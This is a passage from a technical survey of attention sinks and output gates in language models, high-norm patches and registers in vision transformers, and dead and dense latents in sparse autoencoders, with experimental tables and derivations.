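They trained several versions of a 15-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens each. The table gives the average share of attention that went to the first token, along with the largest activation in each layer, averaged over the layers.

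| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| A value for each entry of a head's output | 0.12 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| One value per head | 0.17 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| The same values for all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the value vectors, before attention | 0.22 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
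| The same for every input | 0.34 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| Never below 0.5 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

In layer 21, which had an especially strong sink, the share fell from 83% to 4%.

Each of the weaker versions lacks something a head needs to switch itself off. A gate shared by all heads can't turn off one head while leaving another on. A gate that ignores the input can only weaken a head equally on every input, and a gate that never goes below 0.5 can at most halve a head's output.

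The gate on the value vectors depends on the token being attended to, not on the token attending to it. If the gate shrinks a token's value vector to near zero, it does so for every later position, including those that need the content. Ran-Milo's proof relies on the same conflict between positions. The model with this gate also kept a large sink after its activations had shrunk to about an eighth of their usual size, which is more evidence that sinks don't require massive activations.

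Removing the sink explains little of the drop in perplexity. Sharing the gate across heads left 30% of attention on the first token, yet perplexity was almost as low as with one gate value per head. Qiu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the gate's nonlinearity. Without a nonlinearity, a head's value and output matrices multiply into a single linear map of limited rank. Normalising each head's output without a gate also lowered perplexity, to 5.85.

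The gated models had a clearer advantage on the longest texts. Qiu and colleagues trained models with and without gates to handle texts of 32,000 tokens, and at that length the two scored almost the same on a test of long-context skills, 79.8 and 79.5. When the researchers then stretched the models' position signals to cover 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 at the new length and the ungated one 31.7. They suggest that the learned sink pattern adapts badly when the position signals change, but they don't offer a theoretical explanation.

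### Matching the part to the need

The gate with one value per head is the closest relative of the sink logit. Both multiply the head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{sink logit: }\;\sigma(L_i-\beta)\qquad\qquad\text{gate: }\;\sigma(w\cdot x_i)$$

Neither the sink logit in gpt-oss nor this gate can add a constant to a head's output. If the first-token sink persisted only because it supplied that constant, it should have remained with the gate too, but the first token's share of attention fell to 7.3%. The missing value vector is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the sink persists in gpt-oss. The gate has its own weights $w$, so it can control whether the head is active based on the current token. The sink logit only sets a fixed threshold for scores that the head also uses to choose between tokens.

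The models compared here differ in data and training, so the comparison can't settle the matter. A cleaner test would train one model with a plain sink logit, one whose sink score depends on the query, and one that also has a value vector. For now, the gating results suggest that a designed catch-all must take over whatever the accidental one was doing. Adding a place for surplus attention was not enough to replace the accidental catch-all in gpt-oss or in many heads of MiniMax's pilot. In the models of Qiu and colleagues, a gate that each head could close for particular tokens nearly replaced it, although the gate stores nothing.

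The effect may also depend on model size. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* tested a similar gate in models of about one million parameters and did not reproduce the drop. Changing the training objective but not the architecture removed almost all of the sink in those models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and later Qwen models use output gates, as does Kimi K3. Kimi K3's developers advertise a context window of one million tokens, but they published benchmark scores at that length instead of sink measurements.

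Gates and sink logits do not keep attention heads from going idle. In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, a few heads dominated each layer whether the model used ordinary attention, a sink logit or a gate, and the imbalance appeared earliest with gates. Penalising uneven use of heads raised average benchmark scores by 0.2 to 1.4 points, so some of the idle heads were spare capacity that a different training loss could use.

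### High-norm patches

Vision transformers develop a similar catch-all among their image patches. Darcet and colleagues noticed it in DINOv2, a model trained on unlabelled images. The attention maps of its predecessor, DINO, were clean enough to help software locate objects, but DINOv2's maps had bright spots on empty background. The tokens at those spots had much longer vectors than the others, so researchers call them high-norm patches.

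The spots were the repurposed background patches described earlier. A patch of plain sky looks much like its neighbours, so the model loses little information by overwriting it. When Darcet and colleagues trained models with register tokens, the spots disappeared.

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) retested this account on a wider set of models, including DINOv2, OpenCLIP (trained on captioned images) and DeiT3 (trained on labelled images).

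The claim that attention spots and high-norm patches are the same held for the largest DINOv2 model, which Darcet and colleagues had relied on, but not for the next largest. In that model, some patches drew heavy attention without having unusually long vectors, so someone who looks only for long vectors would miss them.

Large models do develop high-norm patches, as claimed, but small ones often have them too. The high-norm patch vectors in OpenCLIP's base model were longer than those in its much larger "huge" version. DINO had no high-norm patches at any size, and neither did the two smaller DINOv2 models, so size alone can't explain them.

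High-norm patches tended to lie in repetitive parts of the image. In the largest DINOv2 model, they were about 2.5 times as likely as ordinary patches to be in such an area. OpenCLIP and DeiT3 showed a similar pattern.

### What the patches contain

Baxevanakis and colleagues trained linear readouts on single tokens to find out what information the patches hold. One predicted the token's position in the image, one reconstructed the pixels of its patch, and one predicted the class of the whole image. Each cell gives the result for ordinary tokens first, then for high-norm tokens.

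| Model | Position correct (%) | Pixel error | Image class correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, largest | 45.5 / 7.6 | 337 / 926 | 50.0 / 68.3 |
| OpenCLIP, base | 6.8 / 8.2 | 573 / 984 | 59.2 / 69.5 |
| DeiT3, medium | 7.5 / 7.1 | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2 / 79.0 |
| DINOv2, small | 28.1 / 19.2 | 383 / 522 | 55.6 / 57.0 |
| Swin, small | 19.4 / 13.4 | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1 / 76.2 |
| PVT, b2 | 37.8 / 100.0 | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3 / 63.5 |

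"High-norm" here means the longest 2% of vectors in each model, so the small DINOv2 model has entries in both positions even though it has no real outliers. This makes it a useful control.

Results from the first three models support the claim that high-norm patches replace local detail with information about the whole image. Predictions of the image's class are correct 10 to 18 percentage points more often when made from high-norm patches than from ordinary ones, but reconstructions of the patches' own pixels are much less accurate. The position results are less consistent. In OpenCLIP, predictions of a patch's exact position were correct slightly more often for high-norm patches than for ordinary ones, although the wrong predictions were further off.

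Swin and PVT process an image in stages or windows, and they divide the processing differently. PVT would get the same perfect score on position if its longest vectors always occurred at the same place in the grid, so the score doesn't necessarily mean that these tokens hold detailed position information.

The reproduction tested registers only in DINOv2, because the other models have no public version trained with them. Registers cleaned up the attention maps and raised classification accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 points. Giving the register vectors to the final classifier brought no consistent benefit. Much of their information may already be in the CLS token, an extra token that such models use to summarise the image.

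### What a register can see

A register begins with the same vector for every image, just as a BOS token begins with the same vector for every text. But vision transformers usually have no causal mask, so the register can attend to every patch in every layer. Its vector changes as

$$x_{\text{reg}}^{(\ell+1)}=F_\ell\big(x_{\text{reg}}^{(\ell)},\,x_1^{(\ell)},\dots,x_n^{(\ell)}\big)$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the tokens of the $n$ patches (and the other extra tokens appear in the same way). After one attention layer the register can already differ from image to image. A register at the start of a causal language model couldn't do this, because causal masking would cut it off from all the later text.

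Jiang and colleagues found that a linear classifier given only one trained register from a large DINOv2 model named the right ImageNet class for 83.1% of images. Accuracy was 73.3% with a patch from the centre of the image and 85.6% with the CLS token, which is meant to summarise the image. The register therefore held nearly as much information about the image's class as the CLS token, and an analyst who assumed it was empty because it doesn't represent any part of the image would miss that information.

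### Registers without retraining

Jiang and colleagues also found a way to add a register to a trained model. In a base-size OpenCLIP model, high-norm patches appear after the MLP in layer 6, and fewer than ten of that MLP's neurons have consistently high activations at those patches. The researchers call these "register neurons". To find them across several layers, they average each neuron's activation over the high-norm positions in many images and keep the neurons with the highest averages.

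To move the high-norm outliers, the researchers took each register neuron's highest activation, copied it to a chosen token and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high-norm vector then formed at the chosen token. This let them arrange high-norm patches in the shape of a heart, or move the outliers to an extra token outside the image. The same procedure on randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

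The model needs these activations somewhere. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero without providing another place for the activations, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%. When they provided an extra token to hold them, accuracy stayed at its original level. They also propose replacing the token with key-value biases created after training, since the outliers' contribution has to enter the model through either a token or an attention bias.

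The added register also took over the information that the outliers had held. A classifier that read only this token scored 84.5%, the same as one that read an original high-norm patch. Object discovery with DINOv2 improved too. On one collection of photographs, software using DINOv2's features located objects correctly in 32.2% of images without a register, 53.8% with one added after training and 56.2% with trained registers. OpenCLIP's score barely changed, from 30.8% to 30.9%.

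Another experiment shows that a patch loses its local information when it becomes high-norm. CLIP models can misclassify an object if someone writes the name of another object on it. When Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers onto the written text, the success rate of these attacks fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Painting over the text in the image reduced it to 7.6%. Moving the outliers changed about 0.02% of the model's neurons.

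### Information or a constant

A linear classifier can show that a register contains information, but not that the rest of the model uses it. Other results from Jiang and colleagues suggest that much of a register's effect on other tokens is close to constant. When they spread the register neurons' activations over five added registers instead of one, the combined contribution to the last attention layer hardly changed direction (cosine similarity 0.985). When they merged the four trained registers into a single artificial token built from their largest entries, the similarity was 0.834. The trained registers seem to do more than hold large values, but much of their effect remains after the merger.

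An experiment with LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, supports the same conclusion. Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers from its image encoder into an added register and did not pass that register to the language model. The average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. The language model evidently did not need whatever the outliers had held, perhaps because other patches supplied the same information.

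A register can therefore act partly as a fixed bias and still contain a readable summary of the image. To test whether part of that summary affects the output, researchers would have to change that part while leaving the large, constant values alone.

### Background shortcuts without long vectors

Moving the long vectors out of the image doesn't stop background patches from representing the whole scene. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, measured how closely each patch's vector matched the model's summary of the image, then checked whether the best-matching patch lay inside the box around the labelled object. Their Point-in-Box score is the percentage of images where it did.

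| Model | Long vectors | Point-in-Box |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, trained on labels | no | 68.4 |
| Vision transformer, trained on labels | yes | 42.7 |
| The same with registers | no | 41.5 |
| OpenCLIP transformer | yes | 39.8 |
| The same with registers | no | 37.6 |
| DINO transformer | no | 45.3 |

ResNet is an older kind of image model that builds its representation of an image from small neighbourhoods. Registers removed the long vectors from both transformers, but their Point-in-Box scores fell slightly. DINO never had the long vectors, and its score was low as well. The absence of long vectors therefore does not guarantee that each patch's vector describes its own part of the image.

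Shi and colleagues call the underlying behaviour lazy aggregation. Most photographs contain more background than object, and the training label identifies the object but not its location. A transformer can lower its loss by spreading information about the object into the many background tokens and summarising those. In a masking test, hiding the best-matching half of the patches hardly affected accuracy, while hiding the worst-matching 70% lowered it by as much as 60%. Accuracy barely depended on the pixels of the best-matching patches, so the information in their tokens must have come largely from elsewhere in the image.

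The pattern appeared early in training and hardly changed, with Point-in-Box staying between about 42% and 44% while accuracy rose. Two changes to the architecture weakened it. Larger patches, which reduce the share of background tokens, raised the Point-in-Box score from 44% to 52%. In a smaller model, restricting attention to small windows in every layer raised the score from 50.1% to 59.8%. The changes also lowered classification accuracy by about seven and eight percentage points, respectively, so the shortcut seems to come from the same long-range attention that makes the model good at classification.

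Their remedy changes how the model builds its summary. For each entry of the summary vector, it averages only the patches whose values are most stable under a smoothing filter. These patches tend to belong to the object. This raised Point-in-Box from 42.7% to 55.1% for the transformer trained on labels and from 39.8% to 50.1% for CLIP, and the long vectors disappeared. Some of that gain follows from the method itself, since a summary built from selected patches will resemble them. Segmentation is a more independent test, because it compares each patch with the names of objects instead of with the summary. On one standard set of photographs, CLIP's segmentation score rose from 49.0 to 75.0.

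## Dead latents in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can have dead latents, which never activate on the test data. If 70% of an SAE's 32,000 latents are dead, the other 9,600 have to represent everything the SAE captures, so each is more likely to mix several properties.

### Why a dead latent stays dead

Training changes a weight only when a small change in that weight would change the loss. Take a latent $i$ with encoder weights $w_i$, decoder column $d_i$ and value $z_i$, and let $e$ be the reconstruction error. The gradients of the squared error are

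$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial d_i}=-2z_i\,e,\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial w_i}=\begin{cases}-2\,(d_i\cdot e)\,(x-b_{\text{pre}}) & \text{if latent } i \text{ is active}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

On a token where the latent is inactive, $z_i=0$ and both gradients are zero. If the latent is inactive on every token, its own weights never change, and it can become active again only if something else in the SAE changes.

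In a TopK SAE, a latent can die in two ways. Its pre-activation, the number the encoder computes before applying the sparsity rule, may be below zero on every input. Or it may be above zero on some inputs but never among the $k$ largest.

### A constant offset in the activations

Simon and colleagues found that many latents are already dead before training starts. They traced this to entries of the activation vector that have a large, nearly constant value on every token. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent with a weight of −0.01 on the large entry gets a constant −10 from it and never activates, while a latent with a weight of +0.01 gets +10 and activates on every token.

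More generally, let $\mu$ be the average activation vector. The biases start at zero, so the pre-activation splits into a constant and a part that depends on the input:

$$w_i\cdot x=\underbrace{w_i\cdot\mu}_{\text{shift}}+\underbrace{w_i\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The balance between the two depends on

$$\gamma=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each entry. A large $\gamma$ means that the shift outweighs the signal.

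The death rates follow from this ratio. The encoder weights start as random unit vectors, so the shifts of different latents follow a roughly normal distribution with standard deviation $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of entries. One latent's signal varies across inputs with a standard deviation of about $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d$. In a test on $N=100{,}000$ inputs, the largest signal is about $C=\Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)\approx4.26$ standard deviations, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A latent whose shift is further below zero than that has no realistic chance of activating. The $\sqrt d$ cancels, which leaves

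$$P(\text{never above zero})=\Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

Ranking among the top $k$ of $n$ latents is harder than getting above zero. When $\gamma$ is large, the same latents have the highest pre-activations on every input, so a latent has to reach the shift that only $k$ latents exceed:

$$P(\text{never in the top }k)\approx\Phi\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right),\qquad t_k=\Phi^{-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

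For $k=64$ and $n=8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42. The formulas then give these rates:

| | $\gamma=1$ | $\gamma=15$ | Limit for very large $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never above zero | 0.001% | 38.8% | 50% |
| Never in the top 64 | about 3% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| Latents still alive, of 8,192 | about 7,900 | about 130 | 64 |

The second row includes the latents in the first, since a latent that is never above zero doesn't rank either. The second formula is accurate only when $\gamma$ is above about 3, so the 3% is approximate.

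The same offset makes other latents activate on everything. By symmetry, if 38.8% of latents are below zero on all 100,000 inputs at $\gamma=15$, another 38.8% are above zero on all of them. Only about 22% respond to what the input contains. In a TopK SAE, nearly the same 64 latents are active on every input. (What always-on latents represent once training is finished is a separate matter.)

### How well γ predicts death

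On synthetic activations with a single outlier entry, the death rate rose steadily with $\gamma$, as the formulas predict. Simon and colleagues then measured 454 model-layer combinations across language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the death rate was 0.82 for latents that were never above zero and 0.89 for latents that never ranked in the top $k$. These rates are for untrained SAEs, so the correlations don't show how many latents stay dead after training.

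With identical settings, almost no latents were dead in an SAE for GPT-2, while 72% were dead in one for AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Subject matter alone can't explain this difference, because within ESM3, a protein model, the share of dead latents ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

The correlations depend on rescaling every token's activation to the same length before measuring $\gamma$. Without rescaling, the correlation within the vision model DINOv3-7B was −0.61, because the layers with the worst offsets also had the most unequal activation lengths across tokens. The rescaling seems justified, since multiplying a token's activation by a constant doesn't change which latents rank highest on it.

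The first formula also overestimates the share of dead latents in some layers, because it assumes normally distributed signals. In one layer of ESM3, the largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations, instead of the 4.26 expected under a normal distribution. That is enough to activate latents that the formula predicts are dead. At $\gamma=10$, replacing 4.26 with 8 lowers the predicted share from 34% to 21%.

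### Why training repairs it slowly

An SAE has a bias, $b_{\text{pre}}$, that it subtracts from every activation. If training moved this bias to $\mu$, the offset would disappear. Simon and colleagues tracked how long this takes on synthetic data.

Latents that were above zero but never ranked in the top $k$ came back within about 200,000 training steps at $\gamma=20$, because the active latents had reduced their values by then and opened places. Latents stuck below zero recovered much more slowly, and they never recovered when the researchers froze the bias.

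The bias learned about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps when $\gamma$ was 5 or less. After 2 million steps, it had learned only about 90% at $\gamma=20$. When $\gamma$ was 30 or more, it had learned only 50–70%, and 75–90% of the latents were still dead.

The bias learns the mean slowly partly because the active latents represent it first. Their encoder gradients are multiplied by the input, so a large offset speeds up their learning but not the bias's. Once the latents account for the offset, little error remains to move the bias. When the researchers froze all the latents at $\gamma=20$, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps, compared with 87% after a million steps of ordinary training.

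Recovery can also kill latents. As the active latents shrink, some drop below zero and get stuck there. At $\gamma=20$, these new deaths offset about half of the revivals, and at 30 or more, nearly all.

The absolute size of the offset also affects how many dead latents recover. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15 and started with about 98% of latents dead, close to the 98.4% the formula predicts. But AlphaFold3's mean vector is about 160 times as long. After equal training, the share of dead latents fell to 83% for ESM3 and stayed at 98% for AlphaFold3.

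### Mean-centring

The direct fix is to start the bias at the centre of the activations, so the shift is initially zero. This lowered the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5% for AlphaFold3 and from 83% to nearly zero for ESM3. It made almost no difference for GPT-2, which had little offset.

Mean-centring also produced more useful latents. In a middle layer of ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 latents matched 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred SAE with 8,192 latents matched 73.

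The choice of centre matters in a few models. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT, 55% of latents were dead at the start without centring. Centring on the ordinary average raised this to 89%, while centring on the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations) reduced it to zero. A few tokens with extremely long vectors pull the average away from typical tokens. Simon and colleagues link such tokens to attention sinks and registers, so a catch-all inside a model can cause dead latents in an SAE trained on it.

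Centring left many latents dead in Evo1, a model of DNA. The share dead at the start of training fell from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead at the end. Four directions out of 4,096 hold 99% of the variance in Evo1's activations, so the latents aligned with those directions always rank highest. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction eliminated the remaining dead latents.

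Latents can also die during training. In a centred SAE for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, no latents were dead at first, but a strong sparsity penalty killed about 80% of them.

### Resampling and ghost gradients

Researchers developed several ways to revive dead latents before they had this explanation of why latents die. One of them, resampling, periodically gives dead latents new weights that point toward inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. More than half of the latents in a very large SAE could still end up dead.

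Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton proposed ghost gradients as an improvement in the January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The method adds a term to the loss:

1. Mark every latent that has not activated for 2 million tokens as dead.
2. Run the SAE again with only the dead latents, replacing ReLU with an exponential function, which is always positive and always has a slope.
3. Scale their combined output to half the length of the reconstruction error, then penalise the difference between the two.

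The loss usually falls when the dead latents' pre-activations rise, because the output is shorter than its target. The procedure roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

Early results with ghost gradients were good, but the February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported big improvements only on one-layer models and little difference on larger ones. The team also found a bug that marked every latent as dead at the start of training, and removing it made the loss worse. Simon and colleagues found that ghost gradients don't fix deaths caused by an offset. They suspect that the exponential is too small for latents far below zero, since it is about two billionths at a pre-activation of −20.

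The April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a training recipe that omits resampling and ghost gradients because other changes had reduced dead latents to under 1%. In May, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported higher rates at larger scales. Among its SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 2% of latents were dead in the one with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million.

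### AuxK: fitting what is left over

Gao and colleagues introduced the most widely used remedy, an auxiliary loss called AuxK. It also trains dead latents on the reconstruction error $e=x-\hat x$. For each token, it takes the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the highest pre-activations (512 for GPT-2) and uses only these to build an estimate $\hat e$ of the error:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{total}}=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\lVert e-\hat e\rVert_2^2,\qquad \alpha=\tfrac{1}{32}$$

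A latent counts as dead here if it hasn't activated for 10 million tokens. The extra term increases training compute by only about 10%.

AuxK makes the dead latents a catch-all by design, because it trains them to reconstruct the error left by the active latents. What they learn therefore depends on what that error contains. The role can be temporary, because a latent that starts to rank in the top $k$ leaves the dead group and trains on the ordinary loss.

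Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures. With AuxK and an encoder initialized as a copy of the decoder, only 7% were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4. AuxK doesn't account for all of this improvement, because their recipe also initialized the bias at the geometric median, which largely removed the offset that Simon and colleagues describe before AuxK could have any effect.

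Without centring, AuxK helps at moderate $\gamma$ but not at high $\gamma$. The version that Simon and colleagues tested keeps latents from falling below zero while the active ones shrink, but it gives no gradient to latents already below zero and doesn't speed up the bias. At a $\gamma$ of 10 to 20, AuxK can determine whether latents recover fully or die permanently. At 30 or more, it has little effect because most of the stuck latents were below zero from the start. In the middle layer of ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8, AuxK lowered the final death rate from 75% to 25%, while centring kept it near zero.

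AuxK can also train dead latents on the wrong error. Matryoshka SAEs require the first 128 latents to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first 512, and so on. Ordinary AuxK trains a dead latent in the first group on the error of the whole SAE, which is much smaller than the error of the first group alone. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) computed a separate error for each group. This reduced the number of dead latents, but some remained, especially when the SAE could use only about 15 latents per input.

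The January 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes a more recent method that doesn't use the reconstruction error. It applies a small penalty whenever a latent is inactive, which pushes the latent toward its threshold without specifying what it should represent. The method also sets each latent's starting bias so that the latent activates at a fixed rate (1% of inputs in an SAE with a million latents), which compensates for the offset for each latent separately.

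### Live latents that carry little content

Getting rid of dead latents doesn't guarantee a good SAE. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) trained an SAE on 500 million tokens from Qwen3-8B, using AuxK and a bias set to the geometric median. It had no dead latents, but many of its latents responded mainly to the length of the activation vector. The researchers compared this standard SAE with one that scores latents mostly by direction. The standard SAE's latents with no counterpart in the other activated 22 times as much on the longest quarter of activation vectors as on the shortest quarter.

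Neither the standard SAE nor the direction-based SAE had any dead latents, so the dead-latent count could not distinguish them. However, the direction-based SAE's best single latents identified labelled concepts with 81% accuracy, compared with 67% for the standard SAE.

### A rare latent can look dead

Whether a latent counts as dead also depends on the size of the test. If a latent activates on a fraction $p$ of tokens, independently from one token to the next, the chance that it never activates in a test of $T$ tokens is

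$$(1-p)^T\approx e^{-pT}$$

A latent that activates once in 50 million tokens has about an 82% chance ($e^{-0.2}$) of looking dead in a test of 10 million tokens. The table gives this chance for several tests that researchers have used, treating each input or sample as one token.

| Test size | Used by | Active once per million | Active once per 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Simon and colleagues | 90% | 99.8% |
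| 1 million | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 37% | 98% |
| 10 million | Templeton and colleagues | 0.005% | 82% |

A test would need about 150 million tokens to have a 95% chance of catching the rarer latent. Rare latents are harder to catch in real text, because a latent for a rare subject tends to activate several times in one document and then not at all for a long time. If the rarer latent activated in bursts of ten tokens, a burst would come once in 500 million tokens on average, and a test of 10 million tokens would miss it 98% of the time.

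Some of the 22 million latents that Templeton and colleagues counted as dead may therefore activate rarely rather than never. Simon and colleagues found that death rates level off at about 100,000 test examples, which suggests that few latents in their SAEs activate slightly less often than once in 100,000 examples. The finding is only weak evidence about latents that activate once in many millions of tokens.

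A latent that rarely fires does not necessarily represent a rare feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on synthetic data with 16,384 known features and found that the latents they had counted as dead "still fire occasionally". The rarest feature in that data occurs about once in 2,000 samples, so a latent that tracked it properly would fire about 500 times in a million samples. The nearly dead latents were therefore not detecting rare features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think training had settled into a poor solution.

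The Anthropic team reached a similar view of a large group of very rarely active latents in its early SAEs. It suggests that these latents never learned a useful decoder direction, so training pushed their values down whenever they activated. Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model, so a low activation rate alone isn't enough to tell a failed latent from a good detector of something rare.

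AuxK doesn't make that distinction either. A latent that activates once in 50 million tokens would activate about 800 times over the 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used to train their largest SAE, which might be enough to learn something specific. But at any moment, there is an 82% chance that it has been inactive for the past 10 million tokens. AuxK would then treat it as dead and could train it to fit the other latents' errors, overwriting what it had learned.

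## Dense latents in sparse autoencoders

Dense latents, the opposite of dead ones, are active on more than 10% of tokens, and some on as many as half. Researchers usually work out what a latent represents by reading the passages where it is active, which reveals little if it is active in almost every sentence. Dense latents may be a by-product of SAE training or represent something the model tracks on most tokens.

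### The case for a training artefact

Many SAEs control sparsity through the average number of active latents per token, known as $L_0$. This average is the sum of the latents' activation frequencies $f_i$:

$$L_0=\sum_i f_i$$

One latent that is active on half of all tokens adds 0.5 to $L_0$, the same as fifty latents together that are each active on 1% of tokens. The sparsity rule penalizes both cases equally, so a latent that covers a high-variance direction on most tokens is often an efficient way to reduce reconstruction error.

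Gao and colleagues found that if enough latents can be active at once, a whole SAE can imitate principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions along which data vary most. GPT-2's activations have 768 entries, and their SAEs for it had many dense latents when $k$ was 512, with the first signs at 256. The latents seemed noticeably harder to interpret, and removing a single one no longer had a narrow effect.

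A large constant offset in the activations can also keep latents permanently active. The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that individual dense latents change when an SAE starts from different random weights.

In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) describe a dense latent that lay close to the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance. It was active on 20% of tokens, and they could find no meaning in it. It also caused false positives in a common test for hierarchy, in which one latent counts as the parent of another if it is active nearly whenever the other is. Many narrow, interpretable latents passed the test as its children, although their directions were almost unrelated to its own. Density alone wouldn't produce perfect overlap, since a latent active on a random fifth of tokens would cover only about a fifth of another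 latent's activations. In a Tree SAE, a latent can activate only together with its assigned parent, which may explain some of the overlap.

### The case for dense signals

The same workshop paper also contains a reply. Although the individual dense latents changed from one SAE to the next, the subspace they spanned stayed the same. That is what one would expect if the model has several signals that are present on every token. Suppose two such signals have values $a$ and $b$ along perpendicular unit directions $u$ and $v$. Then

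$$a\,u+b\,v=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{u+v}{\sqrt2}+\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{u-v}{\sqrt2}$$

Both sides use two values to rebuild the same vector. If $a$ and $b$ were usually zero, and rarely nonzero together, the left side would need fewer active latents, so training would favour it. When both signals are always present, sparsity doesn't favour either version. An SAE can therefore learn the right plane but arbitrary directions within it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that a dense latent may be a mixture of the model's real signals even if the subspace is right.

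The April 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* looked at dense units in a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of a model's MLPs. Brian Chen and Josh Batson found plausible interpretations for six of the ten densest units, including ones for commas, line breaks and content words. They were surprised that dense units existed, because a transcoder with 30 million units has plenty of room to split a dense unit into narrower ones.

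### Retraining without the dense directions

Sun and colleagues tested whether training would produce dense latents regardless of the data. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and removed the subspace of its dense latents from every activation:

$$x'=x-QQ^{\top}x$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. They then trained a new SAE on $x'$. For the control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents and trained a third SAE. They repeated the whole procedure for SAEs with 16,384 latents and with 32,768.

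The SAE trained without the dense subspace learned virtually no dense latents, while the control still learned many. If training created dense latents from any data, they should have appeared in both SAEs. Longer training didn't get rid of dense latents, whose number stabilized within about 100,000 steps.

The control matches the number of latents but not the variance they account for. The experiment may have removed the directions of greatest variance, leaving nothing worth representing with a dense latent. It also removed any constant offset along those directions. A fairer control would remove an equal share of variance from other directions.

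In the SAEs they examined, one pair of dense latents lay mostly along the first principal component, but the others lay mostly outside the space spanned by the first five. This weakens the sceptic's objection, because it shows that dense latents do more than reconstruct the few directions of greatest variance.

### Pairs that point in opposite directions

Dense latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite weights. To measure this, Sun and colleagues give each latent $i$ an antipodality score:

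$$s_i=\max_{j\neq i}\Big(\operatorname{sim}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)},W_{\text{enc}}^{(j)}\big)\cdot\operatorname{sim}\big(W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)},W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}\big)\Big)$$

Here $\operatorname{sim}$ is cosine similarity, and the weights are the encoder and decoder weights of latents $i$ and $j$. If both similarities are −0.95, the score is about 0.90. Two nearly identical latents would also score high, but in practice scores approached 1 only when both similarities were close to −1. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The same trend appeared in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and in GPT-2. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, another early workshop paper, also describes these pairs.

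The pairs make sense because a latent's value can't be negative. To represent a signal $c$ that goes both ways along a direction $d$, an SAE needs two latents:

$$c\,d=\max(c,0)\,d+\max(-c,0)\,(-d)$$

When two latents represent the positive and negative values of one signal, only one of them is active at a time. If the signal is positive on half of all tokens and negative on the other half, each latent is active on 50% of tokens. A researcher who studies one latent without its partner sees only half of the signal.

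Anthropic's researchers found no such pairs among the dense units of their transcoder. The two units whose meanings were closest to opposite, one for places where a sentence could end and one for places where it probably wouldn't, had a similarity of only −0.14. The researchers explain that a transcoder's units represent transformations, so there's no reason for them to pair up. The pairing therefore seems to come from how SAEs represent a line, even when the line itself exists in the model.

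### Six kinds of dense latent

Sun and colleagues used automatic tests to sort the dense latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 models.

| Class | What the latents track | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Latent 8680 in layer 5 marks the beginnings of paragraphs and ignores extra line breaks |
| Context-binding | The idea that is currently active in a text | A pair in layer 12 separated casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another |
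| Nullspace | Directions that barely affect the output words | Latent 14325 in layer 25 influences how spread out the model's predictions are |
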